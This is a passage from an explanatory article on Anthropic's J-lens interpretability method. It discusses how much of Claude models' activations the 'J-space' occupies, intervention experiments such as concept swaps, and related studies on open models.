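Adding another vector never makes the best reconstruction worse, so we can't use the quality of the fit to decide when to stop. Random directions, which don't represent concepts, also improve the fit a little, especially when the algorithm can choose among many. In 10,000 dimensions, the best of 100,000 random directions reproduces about 0.2 percent of an activation's squared length, and the best 25 together reproduce about 3.5 percent.

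The Anthropic researchers therefore compare the J-lens vectors with a control set of random directions of the same size. They define occupancy as the number of J-lens vectors added before the next one improves the reconstruction by less than the control does. Suppose successive J-lens vectors improve the reconstruction by 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1 percentage points, and random directions improve it by 0.2 points each. The first three vectors add more than a random direction and the fourth adds less, so the occupancy is 3.

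In Claude Sonnet 4.5, occupancy is near zero through the first third of the layers, then rises to a plateau of about 25 across the workspace layers. This figure is the median over token positions, and occupancy varies with the context.

Occupancy depends on the rest of the activation as well as on the concepts. In h, adding "ant" improves the reconstruction by 1/91, or 1.1 percentage points. If the last entry were 30 instead of 9, the squared length would be 910, and "ant" would add only 0.11 points. This is less than the 0.2 points that random directions add in the example, so the occupancy would fall from two to one even though the amount of "ant" stayed the same. Weak concepts can therefore be active without being counted.

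The control could also be too easy to beat. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so J-lens vectors that align more with the high-variance directions would do better than uniformly random ones even if the individual words were irrelevant. A stricter control would use random directions with the same overall spread (covariance) as the J-lens vectors. The researchers use this kind of control when they examine SAE features, but they describe the occupancy control only as random.

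### Shares of different wholes

The best-known figure for the size of the J-space is that it accounts for at most 10 percent of activation variance at each of five workspace layers. To obtain it, the Anthropic researchers set the number of J-lens vectors to the median occupancy at each layer, measured the share of variance the vectors reproduced, and subtracted the share the random control reproduced.

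People often quote this figure without mentioning the subtraction, and the paper's methods section does too. The total share must be higher than this figure by the share that the random directions reproduce. If the control resembles the estimate above, the difference could be a few percentage points.

Two other figures from the same paper are shares of a concept vector and of a probe. A concept vector is the activation just before the model answers a prompt such as "Tell me about France", minus the average for 100 other concepts. The probe is for an unspoken intermediate, such as China in a two-step question. It is the average activation over prompts that imply China in different ways, minus the average over all the intermediates. Both subtractions remove most of what activations have in common, including grammar and prompt format. The remainder is mainly about the concept, but the J-space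 component is still a small part of it.

| The whole | J-lens vectors used | J-space share |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at a workspace layer | Median occupancy, about 25 | At most 10 percent above a random control |
| A concept vector | 16 | 6 to 7 percent (median) |
| A probe for an unspoken intermediate | 25 | Typically 10 to 15 percent |

The most useful finding in the last two rows is that about 93 percent of the model's representation of a concept lies outside the J-space. The non-J-space component therefore includes material about concepts, such as most of what the model represents about France when it is about to discuss France. The two rows don't show that the J-space holds more of a probe than of a concept vector, because they use different numbers of vectors. They also don't subtract a random control.

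A fourth figure, 31 percent, is much larger than the others, but it is a share of whitened variance. It is the average for the oracle lens, an extension that describes activations of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 with a few short phrases instead of single tokens. Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction varies equally, which can change the share a method explains. Suppose an activation has two independent entries with variances of 81 and 1. A method that captures only the second explains 1/82 of the ordinary variance, about 1.2 percent, but half of the whitened variance. Because whitening alone can raise the share this much, we can't tell from the 31 percent how much of the improvement comes from using phrases.

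### Reading a list of 80 words

Occupancy is a count of vectors. To find out how many separate things the J-space can hold, the Anthropic researchers had the model read comma-separated lists of 80 words. At each comma, they counted a list word as present if it ranked among the top 25 tokens of the J-lens at any workspace layer.

When the listed words were unrelated, about six of the words read so far were present at any comma. This number stayed flat as the list grew because words older than the most recent few dropped out. Only one or two were present at a single layer 79 percent of the way through the model. The total across layers is higher because different layers can hold different words.

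Lists from a single category gave a very different result. When the model had read only "shark", its readout included "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". Within the first few items of such a list, nearly all of its 80 words were present, including those the model had not reached yet. Each layer's top 25 can hold only 25 words, so they must have been spread over several layers. The researchers conclude that the model is focusing on the shared category, which it represents through the J-lens vectors of the category's members, rather than recalling the individual words.

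Overlap between J-lens vectors may explain some of this. The experiment ranks tokens by their raw scores, and a word can score well because its vector resembles another word's, as happened with "ant". A strong representation of "animal" could likewise lift dozens of animal names into the top 25, even if the model isn't representing any of them individually. A sparse decomposition of the same activations might list far fewer. Either way, finding 80 animal names in the readout doesn't mean that 80 separate concepts are active.

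A change of category quickly clears the list of active concepts. When eight colours followed eight animals, the first colour removed most of the animals. When the input was four blocks of 20 words, each category appeared at the start of its block, persisted throughout, and disappeared within a few words of the next block. Words could stay present long after the model had read them if the category stayed the same, so they disappear because new material arrives, not simply because more tokens have passed.

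Another experiment shows that the number of concepts the J-space can hold also depends on what the model is doing with them. The model copied a sentence while following an instruction to concentrate on two things at once. With two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, when one appeared at a token, the other also appeared there 46 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent in a control that paired readouts from separate prompts. With a concept and an arithmetic problem, the concept and the computed answer appeared at the same token only 9 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent in the control. The model mostly managed by using different tokens for the two tasks, but the answer reached the top five of the readout in 72 percent of trials, down from 95 percent when the model was told to concentrate only on the arithmetic.

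### Are 25 vectors 25 concepts?

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache think the figure of 25 may be too high because the method counts output tokens, and several tokens can describe facets of a single object or scene. They suggest that the contents may be better understood as one overall state of mind than as dozens of independent items. In a later addition to their commentary, they cite the word-list results and put the number of coherent ideas at one or two per layer and about six in total. Thezvi's blog post *No Space Like J-Space* repeats this as about 25 tracked concepts, of which perhaps six are distinct.

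According to the Anthropic paper, the model may use several vectors together to represent one broader concept, so occupancy is not a count of ideas. The readouts clearly contain redundant entries. For one feature about numerical limits, the top tokens were "limits", "Limit", "limit" and the Spanish "lím". A concept whose name takes two tokens, such as "prompt injection", also appears as two entries.

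But six counts only the unrelated list words that appear in the readout, so it is not a better estimate of the same quantity. It leaves out everything else the J-space may hold at that moment, such as the fact that the text is a list. Reading a list of random nouns is also an unusual task, because nothing requires the model to retain the earlier ones. The J-lens can undercount as well, since a concept without a single-token name may not appear. The safest statement is that about 25 J-lens vectors are active above chance in a typical activation and that they represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, though nobody has measured how many fewer on ordinary text.

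A different measurement also happens to give 25. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, studied small models of the GPT-2 type, with 12 layers and 768 dimensions, and used the participation ratio to measure how many dimensions the activations occupy:

PR = (λ_1 + λ_2 + …)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + …)

The λ's are the variances along the perpendicular directions in which the activations vary independently. With variances of 4 and 1, the ratio is 25/17, or about 1.5. In the middle layers of Oskin's ordinary models, the ratio was about 25.

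The participation ratio describes a whole collection of activations, whereas occupancy describes a single one. If every activation contained exactly one of 25 equally common, perpendicular concepts, the occupancy would be 1 but the participation ratio would be 24, because subtracting the mean removes a dimension. If 25 concepts always rose and fell together, the occupancy could be 25 and the participation ratio would be 1. So the match between the two numbers is a coincidence. Oskin also found that training a model to make its middle layers readable through the unembedding cut the participation ratio to 14 without affecting three standard tests of the model's language ability, so those tests would not have revealed how much the model's working space had narrowed.

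### A small share can have a large influence

Variance measures how large a component is and how much it changes, but not how much the later layers depend on it. Suppose a later layer reads an activation only through its inner product with (1, 0, 0, 0). If the activation is h = (3, 1, 0, 9), the layer receives 3. Changing the last entry from 9 to −9 changes the activation a lot, but the layer still receives 3, whereas changing the first entry from 3 to 0 means it receives 0.

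We should expect the J-space to have a large influence for its size. The J-lens selects directions by how strongly a small change along them affects the output on average, and ignores how large the activations along them usually are. This makes the J-space's small share of the variance less surprising. It also means that some of its influence on what the model says follows directly from how Anthropic defined it. The definition doesn't settle whether the same small component also drives silent reasoning, so researchers test this by replacing each component separately.

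Wang and Reid give an example in which overall similarity is a poor guide to whether a particular concept is preserved. Using the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", they carried an activation forward with an averaged Jacobian and compared the result with the model's actual activation at the later layer. In Qwen3.6-27B, over a distance of 39 layers, the cosine similarity was only 0.19, but "Italy" could still be recovered. In Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times, they carried an activation from one run of the layers into the next. The similarity was higher, between 0.31 and 0.45, but "Italy" could not be recovered.

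We also can't divide influence into percentages as we can with variance. If an output is the product of two components, removing either one reduces it to zero, so each would seem to be responsible for 100 percent of the effect. Saying that the J-space has 10 percent of the variance and a larger percentage of the influence would make sense only if the effects of the two components were additive.

Replacing an activation with its J-space component would discard most of the variance, including most of what the model represents about the listed concepts. A list of active J-lens vectors is therefore only a selection from the activation and a poor substitute for it.

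### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

SAEs, by contrast, are trained to reproduce as much of the activation as possible. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B reproduced 85 percent of the variance with 160 active features. The J-lens vectors account for 10 percent or less, but they weren't fitted to reconstruct activations, so the two figures don't compare performance on the same task. If the last entry of h varied, an SAE would have to learn it first, because missing it would cause the largest reconstruction error. The J-lens would leave that entry out if it had no effect on later words.

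An SAE's features still depend on the random seed even when the SAE reproduces nearly all of the variance. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) trained several types of SAE on DINOv2, an image model. With about 32 active features, they reproduced 93 to 96 percent of the variance. Their scores on one measure of whether different seeds led to the same features ranged from 0.67 to 0.90. Two types that reproduced 95 and 96 percent of the variance were at opposite ends of that range.

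Reproducing the variance also doesn't guarantee that individual features are good for changing a model's behaviour. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) trained an SAE on the activations of a model of telescope images, and the SAE left only 3.2 percent of the variance unexplained. The study then compared 15 such SAEs with a much simpler method, which subtracts the average activation without a property from the average with it. When used to alter the model's internal state, directions from all 15 SAEs did better than random ones, but those from 13 did worse than the simple subtraction. The results varied by up to 18.4 percentage points between random seeds. Whether the same holds for language models is uncertain.

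The part a dictionary leaves unexplained can also matter. In the malware request with scrambled spelling, the origin of the refusal was hidden in that part. The computation someone is looking for may therefore be in a small unexplained share, just as it may be in the J-space's 10 percent.

### How many SAE features lie in the J-space

Another way to measure the size of the J-space is to count how many features in an SAE's dictionary point along a few J-lens vectors. The Anthropic researchers ran each feature's direction through the J-lens and measured the excess kurtosis, κ, of the resulting token scores. κ is high when a few tokens score much higher than the rest. A feature labelled "numeric constraints and ranges" had a κ of 20.9, higher than that of 99.9 percent of features.

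Features that make the model output a particular word next also have a high κ. The researchers call these motor features and exclude them from the count. A feature counts as motor if, in the texts that activate it most strongly, the actual next token is among its top ten J-lens tokens more than 10 percent of the time. The feature for numerical limits stays in the count, since it is active on phrases such as "strictly positive", where the model isn't about to say "limit".

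Most features have a low κ. In a dictionary of a million features from the middle of the model, many of the low-κ features track syntax or formatting. One responds to the loop variable in code that counts down, with a κ of 0.3. Another responds to the first digit of a page range in a citation, with a κ of 0.5. Their top J-lens tokens are unrelated to what activates them. The share of features whose κ exceeds a baseline starts to rise where the workspace layers begin and peaks at about 15 percent of the dictionary, excluding motor features.

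This 15 percent is a share of the features in a dictionary, so it isn't comparable with the shares of variance. It also depends on how the SAE divides up concepts. If training splits one nameable concept into ten narrow features, all ten may count, but a single feature that mixes a nameable concept with something else may not. A high κ shows only that a feature favours a few tokens, not that those tokens' J-lens vectors reproduce most of the feature's direction.

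Features that align with the J-space activate more strongly than the average feature, and in the second half of the workspace layers they also activate less often. Counting dictionary entries therefore overstates how many of the features active at a given moment belong to the J-space in those layers, and understates how strongly each one activates.

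## Testing whether the model uses the concepts that are read out

"Spider" can appear in a readout even if the later layers don't use it. To test whether they do, researchers change the amount of "spider" in the activation, let the forward pass continue, and see how the output changes. Because of how the J-lens selects its directions, changing one will have some effect on the output, so an experiment has to show more than that the output changes.

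### Editing an activation

The researchers behind *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* use three kinds of edit. The simplest is steering, which adds a multiple of a concept's vector v to the activation h:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α weakens it. Ablation removes the concept by subtracting the part of h that lies along v:

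h′ = h − (⟨v, h⟩ / ‖v‖²) v

In the earlier example, the activation is h = (3, 1, 0, 9), with v_spider = (1, 0, 0, 0) and v_ant = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). Ablating "spider" gives (0, 1, 0, 9). Because the two vectors overlap, this also reduces the inner product with v_ant from 2.6 to 0.8. An ablation can therefore weaken similar concepts that the researcher meant to leave alone.

The coordinate swap exchanges two concepts and takes the overlap into account. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors of the concepts, and V⁺ its pseudoinverse. Then

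c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

The pseudoinverse finds the amounts of the two vectors whose sum comes closest to h. Here these are the familiar 2.25 units of "spider" and 1.25 of "ant". Exchanging them means subtracting one unit of "spider" and adding one unit of "ant":

h′ = (3, 1, 0, 9) − (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) = (2.6, 1.8, 0, 9)

The 9, which makes up most of the activation, doesn't change. The edit has length 0.89, and the whole activation has length 9.54. A double-strength swap subtracts and adds twice as much, which would leave 0.25 units of "spider" and 3.25 of "ant".

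The researchers usually make the swap at every token position and across a band of layers. They call these swaps "clamped", which presumably means that they hold the exchanged amounts fixed from layer to layer, because repeating a plain swap at the next layer would undo it.

### Changing what the model reports

In one experiment, the Anthropic researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. "Soccer" stood out in the J-lens at the colon before the answer, and the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" inside the model, it answered "Rugby". They repeated the test across fourteen categories, using replacements that were not among the model's ten most likely answers, and the swaps reliably moved the replacement towards the top of the model's ranking of answers.

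This result is close to guaranteed, because a J-lens vector by definition promotes its own word.

In another experiment, the edit was further from the word it was meant to change. The user's message told the model that someone may have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. The model's answer already began with a claim to have detected one. Without any injection, the most likely next word was "elephant", which also ranked near the top of the J-lens at a comma in the user's message. The researchers then added a single J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", throughout the user's message. The model named the injected concept in most trials.

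The model output "lightning" only at the point in its answer where it had to name the thought. The vector therefore made the concept available for a later report without creating a constant tendency to output the word, which fits the definition of a verbalizable concept. Because the answer already includes a claim of detection, the experiment tests which concept the model names, not whether it detected the injection.

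### Changing a step in an inference

Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from "8" to "6", the number of legs an ant has. The definition doesn't guarantee this result, because it only requires the vector for "ant" to promote the word "ant".

For a larger test, the researchers used 50 two-step factual questions and picked each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate concept. A swap counted as a success if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's most likely output. This happened in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The difference between Haiku and the larger models is eight questions, too few to conclude that larger models rely more on these vectors.

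Swaps can also change what the model plans to write. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 continues with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens shows "fight" at the start of the second line, before the model has written any of it. Swapping "fight" for "light" made the line end in "morning light". The model chose "morning" before it reached the rhyme, so the planned word influenced an earlier one.

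On a Chinese prompt asking for the opposite of "small", the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. Replacing "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer" made the model answer with the Chinese word for "long". The intermediate concept, read out in English, therefore affected the Chinese answer.

In one example, the model chooses between two options, A and B. The prompt gives a history of choices ending in A and mentions whether the last outcome made the model happy or sad. It then tells the model to consider repeating or switching and to reply with a single letter. At the final full stop, the J-lens shows words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these contents between the two versions reversed the model's choice in both directions. A similarity between the vectors for "switch" and "B" would not easily explain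 this, because which letter counts as switching depends on the history in the prompt.

These examples are single prompts, chosen to illustrate the method, and only the two-step questions come with a success rate.

### The same swap in different questions

If later layers use "France" as a concept, replacing it with "China" should change the answer to any question about France. The Anthropic researchers made the same swap in prompts about France's capital, main language and continent, and the model gave the answers for China.

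They then tested countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions per category and twelve ordered pairs of concepts per question. Of the 192 swaps, 76 put the expected answer first, and 101 did at double strength.

At normal strength, the edits succeeded in 40 percent of trials overall, but the rate varied widely by category. They succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none with number words. The other 34 successes came from months and animals, mostly months. In the failed trials, the model usually still gave the correct answer for the original concept, while the expected answer often appeared further down the list. This suggests that many of the edits were too weak, and the improvement from doubling the strength supports this.

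Swaps failed mostly for concepts that were only weakly present in the J-lens beforehand. The researchers measured presence by the cosine similarity between the activation and the concept's J-lens vector. This measure was highest for countries and lowest for number words. They suggest that the model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or that it may represent them along directions that don't match the vectors of the number words.

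Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, writes in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) that a J-lens vector only approximates the direction the model uses. A reader can overlook some noise in a list of words, but ablating along a slightly wrong direction removes only part of the concept. Strengthening the intervention to compensate also adds more of the error to the activation.

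Concepts whose names take several tokens cause further failures, so the Anthropic researchers built a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 words, Claude wrote passages that stop just before the word would appear. The researchers averaged the activations at the ends of these passages, subtracted the average over all words, and corrected for how the activations usually vary. The model answered "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*. Swapping the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the answer to "German", but swapping the J-lens vectors for the first tokens of the two names did not.

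About half of the 112 pairs had names of more than one token. J-lens swaps worked much less often for these pairs than for the others, whereas template swaps worked about equally well for both groups. A failed J-lens swap is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a concept.

### Following a calculation

Arithmetic provides a check on timing because some steps have to come before others. To complete "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", a model can compute 21, then 42, then 49. In Opus 4.5, all three numbers rise together in the J-lens ranking in the early workspace layers. Then 21 reaches the top at about 71 percent of the model's depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers.

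The researchers checked this order with an edit that doesn't use the lens. They averaged the activations over many prompts in which the first sum had some other value, subtracted the average over prompts in which it was 21, and added the difference to the activation at a single layer. This changed the answer to the one implied by the other value, but only at around 71 percent of the model's depth. The same procedure worked for 42 at around 79 percent, and for 49 only in the last few layers. The lens therefore showed each number at about the depth where changing it affected the answer. However, an average activation also includes material from outside the J-space, so this experiment supports the timing of the readout but doesn't show which component caused the effect.

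In coordinate swaps on the same calculation in Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made the model favour 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Both swaps inserted 63, but the model carried out different remaining steps depending on which number 63 replaced. The J-lens also showed "doubled", and swapping this for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

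Swapping the inputs 17 or 4 had essentially no effect, and swapping 7 had only a partial one. The model apparently does the first addition without using the J-space and puts only the result there. These swaps also narrow down what went wrong with the number words, since they show that swapping J-lens vectors for numbers can change a calculation, at least when the model has computed the number itself.

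### Comparing the two components

These swaps don't show that the J-space has a special role, because directions outside it might carry the same concepts and work just as well. To test this, the Anthropic researchers split a representation of each concept into its J-space component and the remainder, and edited the activation with each part separately.

For the experiment on naming an item from a category, the researchers took the concept vectors from their variance measurements and split each into a J-space component and a non-J-space component. Swapping the J-space components put the replacement among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the non-J-space components, which make up by far the larger part of the vectors, did so in 5 percent.

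The researchers also split their probes for the unspoken intermediate concepts in two-step questions into J-space and non-J-space components. They tested 90 questions and counted a trial as a success only if the expected answer came first. Swapping the J-space components succeeded in 61 percent of trials, compared with 28 percent for the non-J-space components.

The 28 percent success rate could still depend on the J-space, because a later layer might detect the new concept outside the J-space and write it back in. The researchers therefore repeated the swaps of the non-J-space components while holding the relevant J-lens amounts at their original values, and success fell to 6 percent.

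| Experiment | Individual J-lens vectors | J-space component | Non-J-space component | Non-J-space component, J-space amounts fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item (replacement in the top five) | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step questions (expected answer first) | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The rows use different criteria for success, so 59 and 61 percent are not comparable. The injected-thought experiment gave a similar result to the naming experiment. The J-space component produced nearly as many reports as the individual J-lens vectors, and the remainder produced few.

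In the naming experiment, the researchers scaled all the edits to the same size. The J-space component has 6 to 7 percent of the concept vector's squared length, so it has only about a quarter of the vector's length. Scaling makes it almost four times as strong, relative to the remainder, as it is in the concept vector. The result therefore measures influence per unit of length, not each component's contribution at its natural size. This matters less for injected thoughts, where the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength.

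The fall from 28 to 6 percent also doesn't show how much influence the non-J-space component has on its own, because holding the J-lens amounts fixed keeps the original concept in the J-space as well as keeping the new one out. If the intermediate concept is China and the replacement is France, the activation contains China in the J-space and France outside it, and the model usually answers for China. So the J-space component usually determines the answer when the two components represent different concepts. The non-J-space component might have more influence if the J-space held neither country.

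### How much follows from the definition

The gap between 59 and 5 percent for verbal report is less impressive than it looks. When the sparse decomposition has fully adjusted its amounts, the remainder is at right angles to every J-lens vector in the active set. In the example, the remainder is (0, 0, 0, 9), and its inner product with both "spider" and "ant" is 0. Under the first-order approximation behind the J-lens, adding such a remainder does not, on average, change the scores of the words in the active set. If the active set for the concept of France includes the vector for "France", as one would expect, the remainder should be poor at making the model say "France".

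Two-step questions are a better test because the answer is something other than the concept's name. The definition implies that the remainder won't promote the word "China" on average, but it doesn't determine whether the remainder can make the model answer a question about China. However, the choice of vectors could still produce the effect in two ways.

One possibility is that the vector for the intermediate concept contains some of the answer. If the vector for "ant" overlaps with the vector for "6", adding "ant" also adds a little "6", and the model doesn't have to infer the answer. Nanda describes a related possibility for the capital of the country that makes champagne. The model might combine a general "Frenchness" with a direction for capital cities to get Paris, without first identifying the country. "France" and "Paris" would both be expressions of Frenchness, and swapping either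 should have about the same effect.

To test for overlap, the Anthropic researchers swapped either the intermediate concepts or the answers at different depths. If the intermediate's vector worked only through the answer it contained, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect about 17 percent earlier at the median. This is good evidence against both explanations for those trials, and Nanda accepts it. The swaps in the calculation also support this, since a vector for 63 that contained the answer could hardly favour 70 in one place and 133 in another.

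The other possibility is that later layers respond strongly to any change along a J-lens vector, because the lens selects directions with a large average effect on the output. The timing of the swaps doesn't rule this out, but the content of the new answers is better evidence against it. Merely disturbing later layers might stop the model from answering "8", but it wouldn't explain why the model answers "6" in particular.

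An experiment on avoiding a word gives even clearer evidence, because the effect is the opposite of what the definition predicts. The prompts implied a concept without naming it, for example France through croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked the model to name either that country or a different one. Across 63 such prompts, on various concepts, ablating the implied concept's J-lens vector in the early workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name the concept. But when the model had to name something else, it wrongly gave the implied concept about five times as often. Removing a vector that on average promotes "France" thus made the model more likely to say "France" when asked for another country. The model had apparently been using the concept to avoid naming it. Ablating the vector of another concept from the same category had a much smaller effect. In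 the late workspace layers, ablating the implied concept's vector made the model less likely to say the word under either instruction.

The probes in the two-step experiment are only partly independent of the lens. The researchers built them from average activations without using the lens, so the J-lens vectors evidently match part of a representation that another method also finds. However, they then used the lens to split each probe, which again favours directions with a strong effect on the output.

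Comparisons with random directions don't solve this problem either, because random directions usually have little average effect on the output. Comparisons with the other lenses don't solve it either. Ablating J-lens vectors changed the model's output about twice as much as ablating logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors on two-step questions, and swaps along J-lens vectors succeeded substantially more often. These results are a good reason to use the J-lens for interventions, but they don't show that the J-space is special. A stricter control would use features that favour no particular words but have as large an average effect on the final activation as the J-lens vectors.

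There is therefore strong evidence that Claude models use J-lens concepts as steps in an inference. The evidence is weaker that the J-space component matters more than the rest of the activation, because the method of dividing the activation favours that component from the start.

### Tests on open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat these edits on Claude, so independent tests have to use open models. Nanda reports that his replication on Qwen 3.6 27B confirmed the core claims. He takes these to be that models store intermediate variables in some kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives useful access to it. He finds the swaps on two-step questions and the choice between A and B especially convincing. He is less sure about the finer claims about the structure of the J-space, and thinks some may not hold for other models.

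The test for overlap gave mixed results in Qwen. On some of the prompts Nanda examined, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. His Frenchness explanation predicts this, so it may be right for some questions even if it fails for most. Another preliminary finding from the replication is that the J-lens shows Chinese characters meaning "what does this mean" on ambiguous sentences, and these characters seem to affect how the model processes the sentences.

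In earlier work cited by the Anthropic paper, researchers used the logit lens to find the unstated entity in a two-step question, then redirected the model's answer by editing the activation along the decoded directions. So the basic result doesn't depend on averaging Jacobians.

The most important result on the other side comes from *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026), a study of what a model does when a tool, a document or a user supplies a possible answer. In one example, the model has to compute 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator reports 137. The model can accept the value, reject it or recalculate. Checking the last digit wouldn't reveal this error, though it would reveal an error if the calculator reported 138.

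Kawada and Kellis describe the outcome with a formula. Let q(y) be the probability the model gives to answer y before seeing the calculator's report, and p(y) the probability afterwards. Then

p(y) ∝ q(y)^w e^φ(y)

φ(y) is zero except for the proposed answer, where it measures how strongly the report pushes the model toward that answer. The exponent w measures how much the model's earlier opinion counts, and it would be 1 for a model that updated by Bayes' rule. On arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose the model initially finds 127 eight times as likely as 137, and the report proposes 137 with φ = 2. The two answers end up almost equally likely if w = 1, but 137 becomes about three times as likely as 127 if w = 0.4.

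They also tested separately whether a model can check an answer and whether it acts on the check. On logic problems, models adopted 93 to 100 percent of the proposed answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. In Llama, they could decode a direction representing the result of the check, but steering along it had virtually no effect on the decision. Steering along the corresponding direction in Gemma did change the decision.

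Kawada and Kellis then traced how the proposed answer reaches the output. Its influence moves from its position in the text to the position of the model's answer 79 percent of the way through Llama's layers and 81 percent of the way through Qwen's. When they divided the activation with the J-lens, the J-space component held none of the state that determines whether Llama adopts the proposed answer, and they reproduced this separation in Qwen. The J-space can therefore contain the verdict the model gives without containing the state that controls its choice.

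This is consistent with the results on two-step questions, because the spider question requires the model to work out a concept that isn't in the text. In the calculator task, the text already contains the proposed answer, and the model only has to decide whether to use it. Anthropic also found tasks that models can do without the J-space, and copying a number from the text may be another.

The J-lens's averaging could also explain the result. A direction that means "use the value supplied" would promote 137 in one prompt and 52 in another, so it would have no consistent effect on any particular number. As in the earlier example with two Jacobians, averaging over contexts would remove most of its effect, and the J-lens would not detect it even if it controlled every decision. A lens based on single tokens may also be a poor fit for numbers. Nanda points out that many models split numbers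 into digits, in which case 137 has no vector of its own.

Even so, the result is a problem for any broader claim that a model's decisions pass through the J-space. Deciding whether to trust a calculator looks like deliberate reasoning, and the state that controls the answer, at 80 percent of the depth, is within the range where Claude's J-space is active. The choice between A and B shows that such a decision can pass through the J-space, at least in Sonnet 4.5. But the instructions in that prompt named the two strategies, so the model had words for them. In the calculator task, the model may never need to put its decision into words.

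Both the models and the tasks differ, so we can't yet tell which difference matters. It would help to run the two-step questions and the calculator task on the same Llama model, with the same lens and the same division of the activation. If the J-space component carried the two-step answers but not the decision about the calculator, the difference in tasks would be the likely explanation. If it carried neither, the problem would more likely be the lens or the assumption that Llama is organized like Claude.

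## Finding the computation that the readout leaves out

The state that decides whether Llama accepts a calculator's answer was missing from its J-space, and nothing in a readout would have revealed this. The J-lens always returns a ranked list of words, and the list looks just as complete when it omits what the model is relying on. To find a gap, we have to know in advance what the list should contain.

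We can look for computation that the readout leaves out by choosing a task that requires a particular piece of information, such as the language of a passage. We then check whether that information appears in the readout, swap it for something else along the J-lens vectors, and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

### The language of a passage

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies this test to eight short passages, each in a recognizable language that the text never names. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name the language, answer a question that depends on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches language partway through. In all four tasks, they swapped the true language's J-lens vector with another language's at the tokens of the question.

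When they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model labeled a Spanish passage as French. The author it named changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, the word for "hello" from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and the currency before the euro from the peseta to the franc. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. Across the eight passages, the model's answers about which language it was, and about facts related to that language, changed to match the swap on essentially every trial, while the other two tasks were largely unaffected.

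"Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all four tasks. The swap is evidence that it doesn't keep the model writing in Spanish when continuing the passage, though someone who saw it near the top of the list might conclude that it does. This evidence covers only the tokens of the question, because the researchers didn't edit the passage itself. The model can still attend to the Spanish words in the passage, so the continuation might depend on J-space content there. The model could also have looked back at the passage when naming the language but evidently didn't rely on it, so it does get the information from different places in the two tasks.

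### The length of a line

Another experiment used eleven passages with line breaks at a fixed width. To continue such a passage properly, the model has to keep track of roughly how many characters fit on a line. The Anthropic researchers asked the model to continue the text, to say how many characters a line had, or to give the first letter of that number. This time they made the swap at every token position, exchanging numbers in the forties for the corresponding numbers in the sixties.

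In one passage, the model broke the line at about the right column, although no number appeared among the top three J-lens tokens anywhere in the prompt. When asked for the length, it answered "46", and numbers appeared at twenty positions. When asked for the first letter, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never had to output one. The swap changed "46" to "65" and "F" to "S", but it didn't move the line break. The other passages showed the same pattern.

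| Task | Information needed | In the readout? | Does the swap change the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the language, or an author who wrote in it | Language | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Language | Yes | Hardly |
| Notice a sentence in another language | Language | Yes | Hardly |
| Break the line | Line length | No | No |
| State the length, or its first letter | Line length | Yes | Yes |

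A concept can therefore be in the readout without being used for the task, or be used without appearing in the readout.

The unmoved line break is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a swap does almost nothing when the activation contains little of either concept. If an activation contains 0.1 units of "46" and none of "66", the swap moves only 0.1 units, so the result mostly repeats what the readout had already shown. In the language experiment, the swap replaced a concept that was clearly present, so its failure to change the continuation is stronger evidence. The line-length experiment's strength is that the model needs the same information in all three tasks, but the number appears in the readout only when the question calls for it.

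Grammar and style behave in the same way. When the researchers asked the model, before a passage leading up to an adjective, for the next word, it answered "unacceptable", and "adjective" did not appear in the readout. When they asked for the next word's part of speech instead, words related to "adjective" appeared at three positions. They found the same pattern for tense, dialect, formality, tone, and singular versus plural. In every case the predicted word fitted the property. For example, the model predicted "colour" in a passage with British spelling. One could look for a suspected property by asking about it before the text and comparing the readouts. But the question also changes the computation, so the comparison shows that the model can name the property without showing how the model uses that property when it isn't asked about it.

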